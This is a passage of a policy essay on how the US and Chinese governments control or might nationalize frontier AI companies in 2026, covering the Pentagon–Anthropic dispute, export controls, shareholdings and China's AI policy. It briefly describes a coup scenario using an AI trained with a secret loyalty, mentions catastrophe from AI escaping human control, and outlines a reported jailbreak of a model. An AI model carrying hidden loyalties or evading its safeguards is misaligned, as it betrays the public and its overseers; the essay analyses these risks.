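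Forethought expects the gain to be smaller, because regulators could slow all the companies at once without a takeover, and teams inside a single project might still race one another. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. Losing these benefits could make a single project riskier.

The effect of a government takeover on the race with China is even less certain. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the US lead and leave more time for caution. But China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And if the government had set up the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to pause when a pause mattered most. Forethought thinks the race would probably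 intensify.

### The danger of concentrated power

Forethought's main objection is about who would control the project. Today, several companies employ experts who could recognize wrongdoing at a competitor, and the companies have a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best models, which spreads the technology's power among customers. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also probably have much closer ties to the White House than any of several companies could, because those companies would all be dealing with the same president.

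In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. They could, for example, train an AI with a secret loyalty, so that it serves a particular person while appearing to serve the public. Fewer independent experts would be inspecting the system, so the conspirators would be less likely to get caught.

Aschenbrenner argues that the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is right about the record, but those restraints depend on people who can refuse. He warns that a chief executive could carry out a coup without the company's employees, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. A president whose orders went to AI systems instead of officers and civil servants could do the same. An official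 chain of command makes an AI project more legitimate, but it doesn't remove this danger and could make it worse.

Careful design could reduce the risk. Forethought suggests that a central project could limit itself to training the basic models and testing their safety, then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But the government could later drop these limits, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. Forethought has seen no plan that seems close to robust enough.

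Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. The answer depends on how one weighs the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control against the risk of a coup. Forethought puts the chance of such a catastrophe below 10%, and acknowledges that many others' estimates are higher. Someone who put the chance at 50% could accept everything Forethought says about coups and still prefer a single project, if they thought it would reduce the risk of losing control substantially. Forethought also thinks that how well a project is run matters much more than how many projects there are.

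### Markets, public ownership and small stakes

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to government stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as outright ownership. He argues that people find out which ideas work when many firms can try them in a market, and that a government with a share in AI would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

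Facebook's history gives his view some support. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), many people in the 2010s took Facebook's dominance for granted and wanted to regulate it as a utility, but teenagers then left the platform. A government that had bought Facebook as essential infrastructure might now regret it.

But markets are better at finding useful products than at preventing harm to people who never bought them. Competition gives a company little reason to pay for protection against a theft that would mainly harm others. Thierer's general rules might address that, so his argument is stronger against state ownership than against compulsory security. People who think AI is advancing too fast may also welcome the slower innovation he warns of.

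*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the left's case for a takeover. It calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control, a claim Aschenbrenner would accept. Readers took Ackerman's October column for a bailout plan, and some had in mind France's nationalizations in the 1980s, when the government paid the companies' owners huge sums. He responded in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, but the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes.

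Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscation would hand their models to that same state. The future left-wing government he is writing for might use them differently, but a later president would inherit the same powers.

Other proposals aim mainly to share the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. It would give the government board seats and the power to block decisions, so it comes close to a takeover. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) defends much smaller, non-voting stakes of 1%, 2% or 5% in companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or energy support. An independent fund would hold the shares, and the companies would get no protection from antitrust law, safety rules or bankruptcy.

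Kalash says companies might agree to give up a small stake because it could be cheaper for them than harsh regulation and would let them claim that the public shares in their success. Because the government would then profit from companies it is supposed to police, he wants to keep the fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

Even if the safeguards worked, the sum per person would be modest. At Anthropic's November valuation of about $2 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $100 billion, or roughly $300 for each person in the United States. A non-voting stake would also give the government no control over what the company trains or releases, so it wouldn't address the fears that lead people to predict a takeover.

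## How the US government can take control of AI companies, and what it did in 2026

Federal law gives a president many ways to control an AI company without owning it, and in 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened several of them, mostly against Anthropic. The table lists these powers only roughly from weakest to strongest, because a weaker legal power can harm a company more, and faster, than a stronger one.

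| Instrument | Who decides | How a company can resist | Use on AI companies by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | White House and companies | Decline to sign | Six companies signed in September |
| Procurement terms | The agency that buys | Give up the sale | Pentagon policy since January |
| "Supply chain risk" designation | Head of the agency | Sue | Anthropic, March |
| Export controls on a model | Commerce Department | Negotiate, since courts can do little | Anthropic, June |
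| Defense Production Act | President and the departments he delegates to | Dispute the order's scope in court | Compulsory reports under Biden, threat against Anthropic in February |
| Equity stake | Company and administration, perhaps Congress | Refuse to sell | Talks with OpenAI |
| State-funded programme | Congress, if it needs much new money | Decline to take part | Companies are partners in one |
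| Seizure | Congress, with narrow exceptions | Sue to stop it or to be paid | None |

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI of any kind. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

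On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on dates for some of these promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Companies normally hire their own auditors in finance too, but those auditors apply accounting rules that their clients didn't write, and a federal board inspects their work.

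The accord itself sets no penalty for breaking it. A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company for misleading them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" again means AI of any kind). The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's report is due after 120 days, on 1 February 2027 if the count began with Clayton's appointment. A president can't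 create new legal powers by setting up a task force, so the force can only recommend measures or coordinate how agencies use the powers they already have.

The Justice Department will deal with Clayton's task force mainly through a task force of its own. The duties of the department's task force include coordinating prosecutions and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These duties are some evidence that the administration is not preparing a takeover, although it is unusual to have an intelligence chief consult churches about consumer technology.

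Some government requests are only formally voluntary. In early June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to Recently Heard's *Trump Administration, OpenAI Discussing Possible Government Stake*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners, a source told CNN (Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). OpenAI said the reviews weren't sustainable, but the request was hard to refuse because the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models that same month.

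### The government as a customer

Like any buyer, the government can refuse a product whose terms it dislikes. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A developer that wants to forbid some legal uses must drop those restrictions for the Pentagon or lose the sale.

This is a weak threat to the largest developers. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, which is very little for a company of its size. The military is also in a weak position if it depends on one supplier. In June Trump signed a directive telling national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", which would make it easier to do without any one vendor.

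### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over contract terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on its internal platform GenAI.mil, and told the company to remove all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

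Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them in the government version of Claude and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used it. The military had accepted the same limits in earlier contracts, and its security agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

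Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, and on 3 March he made the designation official.

"Supply chain risk" is a label the government normally applies to companies with links to foreign adversaries. Hegseth relied on two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude such suppliers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Anthropic's challenge to the designation under that act went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the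 case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also struck down the ban on unrelated business. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin thought officials could not really have feared sabotage, because days before the designation Hegseth had talked of declaring the company essential, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards.

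The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The 2018 act covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a product. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates, and didn't require the government to show malice. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), objects that by this reasoning a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills might also be a supply chain risk.

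The two rulings are legally compatible because the statutes use different words, but they conflict over why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was retaliating for speech, while the Washington majority found that he was responding to failed contract talks. The evidence that nobody feared sabotage doesn't establish his motive, because it also fits a third explanation, that the Pentagon was using the designation to force Anthropic to accept its terms.

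On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, though the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. Until Anthropic wins, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work, and to stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

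On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These limits are much broader than the two Lin describes. Even before the dispute, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations.

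The designation had not worked as a means of control by then. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it kept its two restrictions and still completed a record stock offering. The Pentagon still needed Anthropic's technology, and used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. The designation may have more influence on smaller companies that depend on defence contracts and can't afford two lawsuits.

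### Export controls on finished models

The government interfered much more directly on 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to let any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. Mythos 5 was Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, available only to selected customers. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

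Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, Americans included, because this was the only way it could be sure of complying at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said officials had told it of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak, and that if every model with such a narrow weakness had to be withdrawn, nearly all new releases in the industry would stop. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, and outsiders can't assess it fully because the government didn't publish its evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

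*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the warning came from a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on to officials. Two weeks later Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted all the controls, 18 days after imposing them. By then, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, and to cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department therefore used a licensing rule to obtain safety commitments that no federal statute required.

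It is not clear that the law allowed this. Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that pass to foreigners, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export". But Anthropic's customers send questions to American servers and get answers back, so they have access to a model but never receive its weights. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export. Defenders of the controls can reply that access alone would give a hostile intelligence service much of a model's value.

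Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised a further objection in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Lutnick had relied on the power to control "emerging" technologies, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice. They also asked who decides when access returns. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He could be right if the order rested only on a separate military intelligence rule, which lets the department impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly.

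Courts might never decide whether the export order was lawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the law that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary government action. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but these take months, and a new model can be out of date by then. Anthropic sued over the designation, which had lost it some customers, but negotiated over the export order, which took away its newest products. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

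### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president, who delegates his powers under it to government departments, require companies to fill government orders before anyone else's and to supply information about their industry. The company gets paid, but an executive who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year.

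The government has already used the act on AI companies in a mild way. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information powers to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions would have gone much further. The regulations allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were part of its regular terms. The government could have answered that a company can't defeat the purpose of the act by writing a veto into its contracts. The government's case would have been strongest if it wanted only the existing model under a contract without the two limits.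 An order to retrain Claude to help with something new would have looked like a demand for a product Anthropic doesn't make.

No court has decided this, and that uncertainty may explain why Hegseth chose the designation. The act is still the most likely legal basis for forcing companies to supply AI in a war, when judges are most reluctant to interfere. But it wouldn't let officials choose a company's executives or forbid a training run just because they thought the run was dangerous.

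### Government shareholdings

The government can acquire shares if a company agrees to sell or donate them. Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to the administration in 2025, and the talks became public in June 2026. By July he and his colleagues were proposing that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. Trump said the public could become "a partner". According to Ziady, 5% of OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. The companies had announced no deal by early December.

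Altman has reasons to give shares away. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that a close tie to the government could protect OpenAI from regulation. Officials who own part of a company also have a reason to rescue it, which was one of the objections to Altman's plan.

The control a stake brings depends more on its terms than on its size. In August 2025 the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its single "golden share" in US Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. The company accepted this in June 2025 because its Japanese buyer needed the government's approval for the takeover. An AI developer that needed a licence or a large federal contract might accept a similar veto over the release of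 its models. Such a veto would give the government much more control over AI than the 5% stake Altman offered.

### State-funded programmes

The government could also fund the development of frontier AI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, made an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund the programme and let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, which would put the project ahead of other customers for chips and equipment. The government would have set the goal and paid for the programme, but relied on private companies to carry it out. The Commission only advises, and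 Congress had not created the programme by December 2026.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it is less like the proposal above than that comparison suggests. The Energy Department is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, and training AI models on the data to test hypotheses and run experiments in fields such as fusion and new materials. In December 2025, the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

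The Commission wanted the state to organize a race to AGI, while the Genesis Mission gives scientists better tools. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the Energy Department. The mission could become the basis of a larger project, because the department's laboratories have secure sites, cleared staff and long experience with nuclear weapons work. For now, the mission makes the government a partner and customer of the frontier developers but gives it no say over what they train.

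### Seizure

If the government seizes a company, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. The Constitution also generally bars the president from seizing a company without permission from Congress.

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents kept running the mills under government orders. In June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when it has refused. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against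 it.

A president who seized OpenAI in an emergency would face the same objection, but he might be able to rely on the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote that power with goods like steel and shells in mind, and limited it to articles or materials that it has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic programme. Access to Claude would be hard to fit into that category. The original Defense Production Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

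A majority in both chambers would largely remove these obstacles, but the government would still have to pay for the companies. OpenAI would cost $852 billion at its March valuation. Adding Anthropic at about $2 trillion brings the total to roughly $2.85 trillion, more than half of the roughly $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in fiscal 2025. The price would also depend heavily on the valuation date. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and traded at about $87.63 the next morning, a fall of about 10%, which is worth well over $100 billion for a company of that size. Officials couldn't simply frighten investors and then buy at the lower price, because courts generally ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes.

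The government met both requirements when it took over the railroads in the First World War. A 1916 law let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime. President Wilson used it in December 1917, when freight trains were backed up outside the eastern ports, and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge. Congress then set each company's compensation at a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The owners kept their shares, and most of the managers and workers stayed. The government returned the railroads in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them.

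This formula would suit AI badly. Railroads had steady incomes, whereas AI companies have been spending far more than they earn because investors expect enormous profits later. Rent based on past income would be close to zero, and a court would probably call that unjust. A railroad also depends more on its track than on any particular engineer. The government could seize an AI developer's model weights and computers, but the researchers could resign, and much of the developer's computing power is rented from cloud companies.

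The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than the railroad takeover and lasted longer. A civilian commission took over the Manhattan Project's sites and became the only lawful owner of nuclear fuel and of nearly all the plants that could make it. The act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even if a private citizen produced it. Companies such as General Electric went on running some of the plants, but as contractors. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors.

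The monopoly was cheap to create because the government had paid for nearly everything during the war, whereas private investors have paid for AI. Congress could copy the secrecy rules more easily than the monopoly, by classifying model weights and training methods and requiring a licence to work on them. The government would gain a great deal of control without buying any shares, although researchers would challenge the rules under the First Amendment and companies might claim compensation for models they could no longer sell.

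### Where the United States stood in December 2026

By early December, the furthest the government had gone was to impose export controls on finished models for 18 days. Its designation of Anthropic was still in force, and the voluntary accord covered six companies. It had not issued a compulsory order for AI under the Defense Production Act, bought shares in a frontier developer or seized one.

The stricter test of soft nationalization is whether officials can block training or releases, and the US government has met it only in part. In June, officials stopped Anthropic from offering two models it had already released. They showed no comparable power over training, and the accord doesn't give them one. Their power over releases is insecure, because it rests on a reading of export law that members of both parties have questioned, and the administration has set no public standard for using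 it again. The United States has therefore moved a short way into soft nationalization, through improvised measures that mostly affected one company.

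## China's government, its AI companies and its aims

China's government hasn't nationalized its leading AI developers either, but it has more settled ways of controlling them than the US government does. Its control over releases is the best documented. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Much of the assessment is about politics. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so they let the government block releases in China but give it much less control over training.

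### How Beijing steers companies it does not own

The Communist Party has branches inside private companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. The branch has no formal power to decide which AI models a private company trains, and outsiders can rarely see what it does informally.

Small state shareholdings are better documented. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. A director learns the company's plans early and can object to them, but that doesn't prove this one has ever changed a decision about AI.

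The state has also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, according to Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who testified to a House committee in April. One of the fund's main targets is "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars. The fund is good evidence of what officials want, but its size doesn't show how much any frontier developer has received.

China tightened its travel controls during 2026, though much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials reportedly choose people by the importance of their work as well as by rank. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives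 also needed permission. The published rules are more general. Since 15 September, the government has been able to ban people from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). That rule could easily cover an AI researcher, but it doesn't confirm that officials keep lists of people who need approval.

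Beijing has also intervened in sales of companies and technology. It ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering such exports at once, before the rules were final. It is less clear what counts as exporting a model, which matters a great deal for companies that let anyone download theirs.

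State guidance on chips has held China's AI companies back. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Trump said Beijing had refused to let companies buy the chip because "they want to develop their own", Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports. Remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that China had bought none by the spring. American officials had reason to play down a sale they had been criticized for allowing, but independent analysts also describe the import limits.

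Despite these controls, Graylin describes the companies as fierce competitors with different businesses, rather than parts of a single state project, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from customers abroad, while Z.ai earns most of its revenue by installing models on other companies' own computers. He argues that they began giving their models away for commercial reasons, such as Alibaba's wish to sell cloud services. But he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and says it has recently pushed some to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

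Most of the Chinese government's powers let officials stop something, such as a release or a foreign sale. Making rival companies share their best research, as China does in *AI 2027*, is harder.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

Beijing's main AI policy promotes adoption of the technology. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, sets a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It covers manufacturing, science, health care, education and government services. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" and that they want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries. He says China is competing instead to make models cheaper, get more people to use them and build AI into machines. The Brookings analysis says much the same, but Chan works there, so it adds little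 independent support. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly concludes that the United States is betting on the most capable models and China on deployment at scale.

Some Chinese companies talk about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. AGI also comes up in Chinese policy debate. A collection published in June by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy includes an essay comparing the Chinese and American paths to AGI.

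The government's actions are better evidence for Chan's view than its plans are. Officials who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would probably have let their companies buy every H200 they could get. They would also have been slower to let those companies publish their best models. The October export rules may be a sign that the government's attitude to publishing models is changing.

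Chan's argument faces two objections. The first is that Beijing would hide a race for AGI if it were running one. JPMorganChase points out that neither government has much incentive to disclose its progress, and many people in Washington didn't know how good Chinese models were until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The second is that Beijing could start a race quickly, since it already has so much influence over companies, researchers and chip purchases. China may be emphasizing cheap, widely used AI because it lacks the chips for anything else. Chan himself compares its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Refusing American chips today would make sense if Beijing were preparing for a longer contest.

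Graylin says the Chinese government hadn't known much about DeepSeek's innovations either, which makes the company a poor example of a concealed state programme. A secret programme at the frontier would also need many advanced chips, and China is short of them. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned in the spring to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. If ten Chinese companies each spent at Alibaba's rate and the state pooled all of it, the total would be about $177 billion a year, a little over a quarter of what the four American companies planned.

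China is unlikely to be running a secret national programme to build AGI today. It could more plausibly start one suddenly, particularly if an American breakthrough alarmed its government, but the programme would begin well behind. If Chinese companies keep following American ones closely, as Dan Wang expects, they could reach AGI without a national programme, while their government is still focused mainly on factories.

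### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI models range from two to eight months, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on one Chinese model. Stanford's yearly AI Index compares the scores of the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global (2026).

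| Source | Finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 7 months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Unreleased models, and any recent change that the average hides |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | 4 months behind closed models on average since January 2026 | Chinese models that are not free to download |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind | Other Chinese developers and later models |
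| Caixin Global, April 2026 | Best models 2.7% apart | How long it takes to gain 2.7% |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | 2–3 months behind | How he arrived at the figure |

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, so how far they lag behind the leading models is a rough guide to how far China lags. However, some strong Chinese models, including Doubao, are closed.

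Even people who use the same scores can get different estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scored 145 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beat, or three months if measured from the July model, which it didn't beat. A line drawn through the American scores passes 145 in April, which gives a gap of six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers trend lines for this reason.

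All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic was using models in November that it hadn't released, so the gap between the companies' internal models could be wider, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally advanced models. A gap of roughly four to eight months fits the better-documented estimates. Graylin's lower figure deserves less weight because he is arguing for narrower export controls, and a small gap helps his case.

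People also cite China's electricity, researchers and data as signs that it will catch up. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that these advantages matter little for the most capable models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. That figure excludes younger researchers who never left China, and Graylin notes that about half the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. But Qian's point that power can't replace missing chips is hard to dispute.

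Chinese-made chips supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, a market in which Nvidia once held 90% or more. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its smaller competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. These numbers make China look closer to the US than it is, because each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, and the domestic share can rise just because Nvidia sells less. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity. The main obstacle is manufacturing, because Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They use older machines and print each layer in several steps, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Counts of Chinese chips also leave out smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

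American companies and officials also point to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, to explain how Chinese developers stay so close. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google report similar campaigns. In September the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency called the efforts "aggressive, malicious". China's Commerce Ministry said the claims were baseless and that many AI companies distil models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Foreign Ministry had called similar accusations "utterly groundless" in April, according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

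The ministries' denials are not very persuasive when three American competitors describe the same practice. China's own internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, Gizmodo reported in September. But Chan says distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that American researchers recognize real innovations in papers from Chinese developers. Nobody outside the companies can say how many months of progress distillation accounts for.

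If Chinese developers depend heavily on American outputs, they can follow closely but would struggle to overtake, and a slowdown in the United States would also slow them. It would slow them less if they rely mostly on their own research.

### What worries the Chinese public and officials

Chinese people appear much more hopeful about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents were internet users and were more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. Some may have been reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes. Both probably inflate the 83%, though the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole 44-point difference. The survey is also two years old and covered only products and services,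 so it is weak evidence of how people in China see superintelligence.

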